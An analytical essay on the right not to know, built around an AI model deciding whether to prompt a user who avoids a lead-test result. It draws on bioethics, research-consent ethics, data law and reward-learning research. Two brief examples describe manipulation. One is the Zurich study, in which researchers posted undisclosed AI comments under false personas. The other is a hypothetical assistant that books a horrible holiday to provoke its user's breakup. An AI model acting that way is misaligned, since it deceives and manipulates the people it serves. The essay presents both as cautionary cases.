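The idea that people may refuse information about themselves comes mainly from genetics, where a test can reveal a disease decades before symptoms appear. Article 10 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997) entitles people to know the information collected about their health, but adds that "the wishes of individuals not to be so informed shall be observed". UNESCO's declaration on the human genome, from the same year, gives people a similar choice about genetic results.

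The legal scholar Roberto Andorno defends the right not to know on the basis of autonomy. *The Right to Know* explains his view that disclosing unwanted information takes a decision away from the person it concerns. Disclosure is also irreversible, whereas someone who has stayed ignorant can still change their mind. But Andorno thinks people have this right only if they explicitly claim it. By that standard Ruth does not have it yet, because she has only left an email unopened, which an inattentive landlord would also do.

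Graeme Laurie prefers to base the right not to know on privacy. In *Commentary* (2004), he agrees with Andorno that unsolicited knowledge can harm someone's psychological integrity, but privacy can protect even a person whom nobody has asked whether they want to know. A right based on privacy is also easier to outweigh. According to Berkman's *Is There a Right Not to Know Genetic Information about Oneself?*, Laurie would weigh the intrusion against how serious the disease is, how likely it is to develop and whether doctors can treat it.

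Some critics think autonomy counts against a right not to know, since nobody can make a good decision about a danger they don't know exists. Davies and Savulescu (2020), in *The Right Not to Know*, conclude that autonomy doesn't support an unlimited right even when understood as doing what one wants, and doesn't rule the right out even when understood as a duty to govern oneself. Dive (2021), in *From a Right to a Preference*, argues that doctors should treat not wanting to know as a preference and weigh it alongside other considerations.

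Berkman's own criticism is more practical. In 2013, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics recommended that laboratories sequencing a patient's genome also look for a short list of serious, treatable conditions. Doctors would report any they found without asking whether the patient wanted to know. The college let patients opt out after heavy criticism. Berkman thinks the original policy was right. In a survey of nearly 5,000 people, 98% wanted to know about preventable life-threatening conditions, and research suggests that people overestimate how long bad news will distress them. His argument excludes untreatable diseases like Huntington's.

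He also points out that many patients don't read consent forms carefully. Because so few people want to remain ignorant, even a low error rate can make most refusals mistaken. Suppose that 20 patients in 1,000 don't want to know and all of them opt out. If 3% of the other 980 opt out by mistake, that adds about 29 people, so 29 of the 49 refusals are errors. A doctor who respects all 49 will fail to warn some people who wanted a warning.

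However, that argument supports asking twice better than it supports not asking. The clinic could ask all 49 again, in plainer words, before anyone analyses their genomes. Berkman considers it unrealistic to keep updating people's preferences over the years, but asking one extra question takes little effort. The survey answers were also hypothetical, and evidence that most people cope with bad news doesn't show that a particular patient will.

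### When someone else bears the risk

The case for respecting a person's ignorance is much weaker when that ignorance endangers others. The World Medical Association recognises a patient's right not to be informed unless someone else's life depends on the patient being told. Article 26 of the Council of Europe's convention lets the law restrict this right in order to protect other people's rights and freedoms. In genetics, the people at risk are usually relatives who may carry the same gene.

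Ruth's claim is weaker still, because the result describes the water in a flat where somebody else's child lives. The city can protect the child by writing to the tenant, who has a strong claim to know what his daughter is drinking. Ruth might well hear the result from him, but her wish to avoid it is a poor reason to keep it from him.

If Ruth knows that the assistant will tell her only if the water is dangerous, she can infer from its silence that the water is safe, so this compromise wouldn't preserve her ignorance either. Similarly, a patient who asks to hear only about treatable diseases can infer from silence that none was found. An exception that protects other people is often worth having, but anyone who knows about it can learn something from silence.

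### Inflicted insight

In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor, but many volunteers continued to the highest voltage. They were left knowing what they had been willing to do. Baumrind (1964), in *Some thoughts on ethics of research*, objected that participants have a right to expect a psychologist to show some concern for their welfare. She later called giving people unwanted knowledge about themselves "inflicting insight".

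The psychologist Gregory Kimble, in a paper in *Appendix Belmont Report Vol 2*, notes that about 60% of Milgram's volunteers gave the strongest shock, while psychiatrists had predicted 1% and students 3%. Researchers therefore couldn't have known how many volunteers would face this risk without running the experiment. Milgram replied to his critics that 84% of participants had told him they were glad to have taken part and only about 1% were sorry. This is evidence against the worst fears, but people who have just done something shameful for science have a reason to think the science was worthwhile.

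The Belmont Report, which set out ethical principles for American research in 1979, allows researchers to withhold information on three conditions. The secrecy must be necessary for the study, the undisclosed risks must be no more than minimal, and there must be an adequate plan for debriefing participants "when appropriate". The Online Ethics Center's *Author's Commentary on "Do the Ends Justify the Means?"* points out that the last two conditions can conflict. In a study of conformity, the experiment may be harmless, but participants learn in the debriefing that they gave in to the group. Researchers can avoid this by not telling them, but they would then be deciding what participants can bear to know about themselves.

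Researchers can soften the insight by telling participants that most people reacted the same way. They can also explain what the study measured without telling each person how they did, and let anyone who wants their own result ask for it. The American Psychological Association's current code requires psychologists to explain any deception as early as feasible and to let participants withdraw their data. It also lets them delay or withhold other parts of a debriefing for humane reasons, as long as they take steps to reduce the risk of harm.

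An assistant also has reason to be careful because its insight may be false. Even a good experiment on a large group leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one person's motive. If the assistant wrongly tells Ruth that she was protecting her money, the accusation may hurt her. It may also convince her that she had a motive she didn't have, since participants in the choice-blindness experiments sincerely explained choices they had never made.

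### Mental privacy and the law

People often guess at each other's motives without wronging anyone. Ruth's neighbour may have decided long ago that she is frightened of the lead. But an assistant has years of records, and it can use its guess to choose what she sees. The company behind it could sell the guess to a firm that makes water filters, which would then know whether to frighten or flatter her. If she never learns that the guess exists, she can't correct it.

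In 2017, Andorno and Marcello Ienca proposed a human right to mental privacy, mainly in response to devices that record brain activity. Laws that protect such recordings may not help Ruth. California's 2024 law on neural data, for example, covers measurements of the nervous system but excludes anything inferred from other data. An accurate guess at her motive based on her inbox would fall outside that definition, even if it revealed more than a brain scan.

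The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is more useful here because it covers any information relating to an identifiable person. Its definition of profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's interests, health or behaviour. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, so opinions can count too. In 2022 it held that the stricter rules for sensitive data can apply to data that reveal something sensitive only indirectly. A note that Nadia dreads her blood-sugar reports would probably fall under those rules.

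The company would therefore need a legal basis for making such guesses and would have to tell users what it does with their data. Users can also ask to see what it holds about them. This right of access suits people who might not want to know, since someone like Ruth can choose whether to request her file. But the lawyer Sandra Wachter and the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that the law gives people much less control over inferences than over data they supplied themselves. Users would find it hard to correct a guess about their motives when nobody can prove what those motives were.

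Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A misleading subject line that gets Ruth to open the link would rarely meet all these conditions, so complying with Article 5 doesn't make a test ethical.

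The Act also regulates emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. Unopened emails don't normally count as biometric data, but readings from Nadia's watch might. Organisations that use such a system must tell people that it is operating, but don't have to tell them what it has concluded.

### The consent problem

Asking Ruth whether she wants to know her result, in order to respect her wishes, can itself reveal information about the result. Suppose that 10 flats in 100 have high lead. An official who already has the results asks all 10 of those owners whether they want to know, along with 9 of the other 90. Ruth's chance of a bad result rises from 10% before she is asked to 10 in 19, or 53%, afterward.

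The official can avoid this by asking every owner the same question, preferably before anyone tests the water. An assistant that has already read the result must keep it from affecting when or how the assistant asks, so it would be safer not to read it. If Ruth has only been inattentive, she will still learn from a question asked of everyone that a result exists, but she wouldn't object to that.

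Asking for consent to a test of motives is harder, because the request can change what the test measures. If the assistant tells Ruth it wants to find out whether she avoids bad news to protect her self-image, she will probably open the link to prove that she doesn't. With a vaguer request, she would behave more naturally but know less about what she was agreeing to.

The Online Ethics Center describes a scale by the psychologist Joan Sieber that ranks arrangements by how much control they leave participants. At the top, people agree to experience one of several known conditions without knowing which. Next, they agree that researchers will keep something from them, and below that they waive the right to be informed. Further down, they consent based on a false description. At the bottom, they don't know that they are in a study.

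Consent to a range of tests belongs at the top of the scale. The assistant could show Ruth a list of things it might vary, such as the timing of reminders, their wording and the order of her inbox. She could exclude whole subjects, including anything about her children. She might behave unnaturally for a few weeks, but it's hard to stay on guard against changes that could happen on any day. This is the best available solution, although it works better for things she deals with every day than for a single email about lead.

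General advance consent is weaker. A line in the terms of service saying that the company may run experiments doesn't tell Ruth that one of them might concern her conscience, and she probably won't read it. American federal rules accept advance agreement to deception for some brief, harmless behavioural studies, but participants must know that they may be misled. For biomedical research, Article 16 of the Council of Europe's convention requires express and specific consent. Under the convention, danger to someone else can justify telling patients what they didn't want to hear, but Article 26 doesn't allow countries to relax the consent requirement for research even then.

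With deferred consent, the assistant runs the test and asks afterwards whether it may keep the data. Emergency medicine sometimes works this way because an unconscious patient can't answer, but Ruth can. If she refuses, the company can delete the record but can't undo what the test did to her. She also learns from the request that she was tested, and explaining the test's purpose may give her the insight she would have refused. Deferred consent is therefore suitable only for tests so mild that almost nobody would mind having taken part.

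### How people judge experiments

People can object to an experiment even if they accept every option it compares. Michelle Meyer and colleagues found this in 2019 in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital could remind doctors of safety precautions by printing them on the doctors' badges or on posters. Participants generally approved of either method when the hospital used it for everyone, but they were much more likely to object when the hospital randomly assigned patients to one or the other to find out which saved more lives.

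Other researchers disagree about how general this is. Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn found that people disliked companies' experiments no more than they disliked the worst policy being tested. Either way, randomising Ruth's reminders may annoy her more than a fixed rule would, even though the fixed rule might serve her worse and her assistant's designers might learn nothing from it. Such objections are a good reason to explain an experiment and ask permission, but they don't show that a careful experiment is worse than an untested policy.

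Real scandals have involved more than randomisation. In 2012, Facebook reduced the number of happy or sad posts that some users saw, in a study of 689,003 people. Those who saw fewer happy posts used slightly fewer positive words, a difference of about one word in a thousand. Facebook relied on its general data policy for consent. Despite the small effect, many users were furious when the study came out in 2014, because the company had tried to change people's feelings without telling them. The journal that published it later expressed concern that the study might not have fully followed the principles of getting informed consent and letting people opt out.

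In a study that came to light in April 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Some were written as if by a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some replies, the researchers first used another AI model to infer the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. The forum's moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

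The Zurich study was at the bottom of Sieber's scale and combined secret inference with lies. An assistant that varies its reminders with Ruth's permission would do neither. But the participants in these scandals eventually found out, which left them better off than Ruth in at least that respect.

Secret tests can also make people distrust real warnings. The Online Ethics Center recounts that in 1973, students in Seattle saw a real shooting on their way to class and didn't help the victim. Some later said they had taken it for a psychology experiment. If Ruth suspects that her assistant tests her with alarming messages, she may ignore a genuine one about the water. But the center also cites eight studies suggesting that deception bothers participants less than it bothers the committees that review research.

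### Does chosen ignorance deserve respect?

Respecting Ruth's ignorance would be easier to defend if staying ignorant made sense for her. In *Motivated ignorance, rationality, and democratic politics*, Williams (2020) distinguishes people who don't want the trouble of getting information from people who don't want to have it. He argues the second kind of ignorance can be rational if it responds to how knowing would help or harm the person. A union leader may avoid polling her members because she can bargain harder if she doesn't know they would settle. Someone may avoid news that would only make them miserable. Williams thinks ignorance can be rational even if people aren't aware of choosing it.

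On this account, dread could be a sensible reason for Ruth not to look, at least where her own children are concerned. Image concern could be one too, if she cares more about money and comfort than about her tenant. But Williams discusses whether ignorance serves a person's own ends, and he accepts that it can be unethical when it harms others. His main example is voters who remain ignorant about climate change because knowing the truth would lower their standing among their friends.

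In *Self-Deception as a Moral Failure*, MacKenzie thinks that people can wrong themselves by avoiding the truth. Her example is Florence Foster Jenkins, a New York socialite who loved opera and sang terribly but believed she sang well. Jenkins deceived herself because she cared about music, but her self-deception kept her from treating music as something worth doing well. MacKenzie argues that we owe it to ourselves to take our values seriously, and that self-deception gets in the way.

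This criticism fits Ruth if she values being a fair landlord and stays ignorant to keep thinking of herself as one. Her ignorance protects that belief but prevents her from acting fairly. The criticism fits less well if she openly admits that she can't face the result, because then she isn't deceiving herself. MacKenzie also allows exceptions, such as a dying patient who may be better off believing that she will recover, although she loses the chance to face the end of her life as it really is.

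The two views are compatible, since Ruth could serve her own interests and still fail to live up to her own values. But even if MacKenzie is right, a duty Ruth owes to herself doesn't automatically give an assistant, or anyone else, permission to enforce it. Chosen ignorance deserves respect by default when the harm falls on the person who chose it, and much less when it falls on a child. An assistant can often tell who would be harmed without knowing anything about the motive.

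### What each intervention discloses

If Ruth agrees to some tests, the assistant should start with those that disclose the least. The table ranks several of the earlier interventions by how much she would learn from them about the water, assuming every owner gets the same treatment.

| Intervention | What Ruth learns about the result | What she may learn about herself |
|---|---|---|
| The city offers to pay for pipes | Almost nothing | Whether money was stopping her |
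| The city pays £5 for opening the link | Almost nothing | Whether a small sum is enough |
| The assistant sends a reminder | That it is waiting | Whether she had forgotten |
| The website forces a choice | That it is waiting | Whether she will refuse openly |
| The assistant asks why she hasn't looked | That it is waiting | Whatever motive the question suggests |
| The city announces that no flat has dangerous lead | The part that matters most | Whether fear was stopping her |
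| The assistant reads her the result | All of it | What she does once she knows |

The incentives come first only if the city makes the same offer to everyone. If it offered to pay only where the lead was high, people would learn their result from the offer. The announcement is an option only if it is true.

An intervention may be wrong even if it discloses little. Secretly giving Ruth a drug like L-DOPA wouldn't reveal anything to her about her water, but it would be far worse than reading her the result.

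## When knowing the motive changes what a value learner should do

Even a harmless test wastes Ruth's time if the assistant would do the same thing whatever the result. The difference between two motives matters to the assistant only if they call for different actions. Even then, learning the motive is worth no more than the assistant gains by switching to the better action.

### What a diagnosis is worth

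Suppose the assistant has narrowed Ruth's possible motives to inattention, with probability 0.6, and dread, with probability 0.4. It can prompt her to open her result or stay silent. A prompt is worth 5 to her if she overlooked the email and −5 if she dreads the news, and silence is worth 0. Assume for now that only Ruth is affected.

If the assistant has to act without knowing Ruth's motive, it should prompt her, because prompting is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 on average. If it knew her motive, it could prompt her if she is forgetful and leave her alone if she is frightened, which is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3 on average. A probe of her motive is therefore worth at most 3 − 1 = 2, and the assistant has to subtract any burden the probe puts on her and any wrong it does her.

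The assistant could also take a third option, a gentle offer, in which it tells Ruth that a result has arrived and lets her open it, postpone it or ask not to hear about it again. This is worth 4 if she was inattentive, because she might skim past it, and −0.5 if she dreads the result, because she can dismiss it in a second.

| Action | Inattention | Dread | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 5 | −5 | 1 |
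| Gentle offer | 4 | −0.5 | 2.2 |
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best action if the motive is known | 5 | 0 | 3 |

Acting without knowing the motive now yields 2.2, so a probe is worth at most 0.8. The gentle offer is the best choice whenever the probability of inattention is between 11% and 82%, although another action would be better whichever motive Ruth had, if the assistant knew it. The assistant usually has only a rough idea of why Ruth hasn't looked, but that is enough to choose well.

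Real probes also make mistakes. A probe that identifies the motive correctly 80% of the time is worth 1 if the assistant can only prompt or stay silent, but just 0.12 if it can also make the gentle offer. With the gentle offer available, a probe that is right 70% of the time is worth nothing, because the gentle offer is the best action whether the result moves the probability of inattention to 78% or to 39%.

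A robust action like this can replace a diagnosis, but one isn't always available. If the offer were so vague that a forgetful Ruth usually missed it (worth 1) and a frightened Ruth still worried about it (worth −3), its average value would be −0.6, and the assistant would do better to say nothing.

### Which ambiguities are harmless

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general version of this rule for reward functions. Let *f*(R) be the data that someone with reward function R would produce, given unlimited observation, and let *g*(R) be what the learner wants to work out from R, such as the best policy. The learner can tolerate the ambiguity in its data if, for every pair of reward functions,

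*f*(R₁) = *f*(R₂) implies *g*(R₁) = *g*(R₂).

A value learner doesn't need to find the true reward function if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same output. The same test works for pairs of planner and reward function. Inattention and dread would both lead her to leave the link unopened, and the assistant can ignore this ambiguity when choosing a folder for the city's email, but not when deciding whether to prompt her.

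Potential shaping is one harmless case, because it never changes which policy is best in a given environment.

This tolerance can disappear when the environment changes. Suppose half of all results are bad, and a learner works out from Ruth's choices that opening one is worth 0 to her on average. She may not care about the news, or good news may be worth 10 to her and bad news −10, or 1,000 and −1,000. If 90% of results later turn out bad, opening one is worth 0, −8 or −800, and the learner can't tell which from her earlier choices. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the chances of different outcomes change, then for any values we choose for the affected actions, some reward function gives them those values and still fits all the original data. The proof requires that rewards can depend on how an action turns out, which is a natural assumption about news. An assistant changes Ruth's circumstances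 whenever it acts, so an ambiguity that was harmless while it only watched may start to matter.

The learner also needs to know how strongly Ruth feels. If prompting a frightened Ruth were worth −50 instead of −5, her preferences would stay in the same order, but the average value of a prompt would fall from 1 to −17. Skalse and colleagues point out that the order alone isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain.

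### Asking only when the answer matters

In an interview on the podcast TalkRL, the AI researcher Rohin Shah compared two designs for a helpful machine. In *reward learning*, one module works out what a person wants and another acts on its conclusion. In *assistance*, a single system does both, treating the person's reward function as unknown and planning for the possibility of learning more about it later.

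In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. An assistive robot can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask her about the filling and finish the pie. A reward learner that has to settle what she wants before it starts can't make this plan. Similarly, recording the deadline for a grant towards new pipes is useful whatever Ruth's motive, so her assistant could do that and ask her nothing until the deadline approaches.

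Shah adds that an assistive system can limit its questions to those that affect its plans. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) shows how a badly designed learner wastes effort on irrelevant questions. In its example, an agent must learn whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the mother it would ask always answers "banker". An agent that can use her predictable answer in advance goes straight to the money and earns a reward of 9.9. An agent that can't use the answer until it hears it makes a detour to ask her and earns 9.5.

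*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to assistants that use ordinary language. Its system lists several guesses about what a user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. Before asking a question, it simulates the answer under each guess and estimates how much better it could act afterwards. It asks only if the expected result, minus a penalty for the question and answer, is better than that of acting immediately.

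Much of what an assistant could learn about a user evidently makes no difference to how well it can help. In one test, the system planned meals in a simulated kitchen for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56–59% of these preferences, while a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, two methods designed to reduce uncertainty about the user were nearly as accurate as the system, but with one of the language models tested, they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

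When users could correct a wrong answer, the system often answered first and relied on the correction. The gentle offer works similarly, because the assistant knows to stop if Ruth dismisses it. But a correction helps only if the first action can be undone, and Ruth can't unlearn a result. The tests also used simulated users, and the system considers the value of only one question at a time. Real people may give sincere but false answers about their motives, which would make a question less valuable than the system calculates.

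Ruth's assistant is uncertain about how she plans as well as what she wants. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes an assistant that advises people instead of deciding for them, and learns about their biases and goals together, to the extent that these affect its advice. That is closer to her case, but assistants of this general kind are still hard to build for complicated settings. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) note in *AssistanceZero* that earlier research had explored them only in simple settings.

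*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) avoids diagnosing the motive by proposing that an assistant should increase a person's ability to influence their environment, whatever they want to do with it. For Ruth, that might mean keeping the link easy to find and the grant available. However, this serves some of her possible motives better than others. If she is protecting her self-image, she may not want more options, because an easy link weakens her excuse for not looking.

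### What each motive recommends

If Ruth was inattentive, the assistant should remind her clearly, at a time when she can do something about the result. If she dreads the news and nothing useful depends on it, the assistant should stay silent. If something useful does depend on it, the assistant can try to find a way for her to act without hearing the news. For example, it could suggest fitting a filter that removes lead, which would make the water safer without telling her what her children drank.

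If Ruth's motive is image concern, the assistant can soften the consequences of looking by telling her about grants or a plumber who accepts instalments. It shouldn't assure her that a fair landlord could ignore a bad result. That might also get her to open the link, but it would be worse for her tenant. If she is indifferent because she has already booked a plumber, the assistant should leave her alone. If she is callous, she has no use for a reminder either, but leaving her alone does nothing for the child.

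The filter is a good suggestion for nearly all of these Ruths. It costs much less than new pipes, so even a landlord who cares only a little about her tenant might agree to it. But somebody has to maintain it, and it could give Ruth a new excuse never to look.

Ruth's motive matters less when her ignorance could harm someone else. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the water is high in lead, and that warning the tenant would then be worth 100 to his family. Getting the result to him is worth 10 on average. If this makes Ruth worse off by at most 5, it is better than silence by at least 5 whatever her motive, so probing her motive would not improve that decision.

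The motive may still affect how the assistant raises the subject. It could offer to ask the city to send the result straight to the tenant, so Ruth doesn't have to read it. She might be relieved if she is frightened, but if she is protecting her money she might refuse, since the tenant could then ask for new pipes. If she refuses, the assistant has a good reason not to write to the tenant secretly, because people couldn't trust software with their email if it did this. But it shouldn't hide the city's letters or help her pretend that no result exists. The city can still write to the tenant itself.

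### Who gains from being told

The values in the worked example are invented, but researchers have measured how much people value some kinds of information they didn't ask for. In *Welfare effects of nudges*, Thunström (2019) asked 417 Americans to imagine choosing between two restaurant meals, one with 500 calories and one with 1,000. Of these, 42% expected to feel good about seeing the calorie counts, 37% neutral and 21% bad.

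Their choices between pairs of offers also showed how much they would pay to see the counts, or to avoid seeing them. On average they valued the information at 39 cents, but 45% of them put a negative value on it. A restaurant that labels every meal therefore benefits its customers on average, but gives nearly half of them information they would rather not have.

Fewer people expected to feel bad about the counts than put a negative value on them, so dread can't be the whole explanation. Some may have been indifferent and happened to pick the offer without the counts when the prices were close. The choices were also hypothetical, and people tend to overstate what they would pay.

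These figures allow a rough estimate of the value of knowing who wants to see the counts. If people's values follow a bell curve with the average and spread that Thunström reports, showing the counts only to those who want them would be worth about $1.08 a person instead of 39 cents. The restaurant could do this without knowing anyone's motive by providing the counts on request.

But people's preferences about what to see may not serve them best. People with low self-control over eating tended to feel worse about the calorie counts and to respond to them less. They valued the information least, though acting on it could have benefited their health most. In an earlier summary, *Incidence of an Emotional Tax* (2018), Thunström warned that such people might avoid the labels and miss the long-term benefits. Showing counts only on request would respect their wishes but might leave their health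 worse.

Other kinds of information also help some people and harm others. Thunström describes research in which reports on home energy use benefited most households but made some worse off. The benefit of reminders to give to charity depended heavily on how unpleasant they were to receive. That unpleasantness may sometimes be brief. In *Facing it*, a laboratory study, calorie information about popcorn affected some people's emotions while they were choosing but not while they watched film clips afterwards. If Ruth is frightened, she might also recover quickly from a prompt, although learning that her children drank lead for fifteen years would be much worse than learning the calories in a snack.

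### Which of Ruth's wishes to serve

Suppose the assistant becomes certain that Ruth's motive is image concern. She wants not to know, but on reflection she would want to be a landlord who finds out and replaces the pipes. A prompt might be worth −4 by the first wish and 6 by the second. More evidence about her motive can't settle which number to use, because she has both wishes. Choosing between them requires a normative assumption that a learner can't get from behaviour alone.

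The essay *The self-unalignment problem* discusses how an AI system should serve people whose own aims conflict. It models a person as a set of parts with different goals and a process that combines those goals into actions. One option is to serve whatever that process produces. For Ruth, this means respecting her choice to leave the link closed. The case for this option is that it is her life, and that an assistant allowed to override her choices whenever it thinks she would regret them could justify almost anything.

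The essay illustrates that danger with an example in which a person asks an assistant to choose a holiday destination for them and their partner. The assistant simulates years of the person's thoughts and concludes that, deep down, they want to break up, so it tries to provoke a quarrel by booking somewhere horrible.

But serving only what people ask for neglects the conflicting desires they overrode in asking. In the essay's example, someone asks for help to be more productive at work, and the assistant could achieve this by making them stop caring about friends, family, sport and art.

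The other option is to serve the wish she would endorse on reflection. Her concern for her image gives this some support, since she wouldn't need an excuse if fairness meant nothing to her. But she may care only about seeming fair. Nobody knows what she would conclude after long reflection, and the answer might depend on how she reflected. The essay makes a similar objection to relying on people's preferences about their preferences, which can also conflict and may settle in many different ways.

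The assistant could ask Ruth in advance, when no result is waiting, which of her wishes to follow if they conflict. A commenter on the essay argues that thinking and arguing about values is part of what people value, so an AI system should leave such decisions to them when it can. Asking in advance leaves the decision to Ruth, but it still favours what she wants when she is calm over what she wants when a result is waiting in her inbox.

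When the decision affects only her, the better default is to follow her current choice and keep the result available in case she changes her mind. This default is much weaker if waiting would do serious harm, as it might with a treatable disease.
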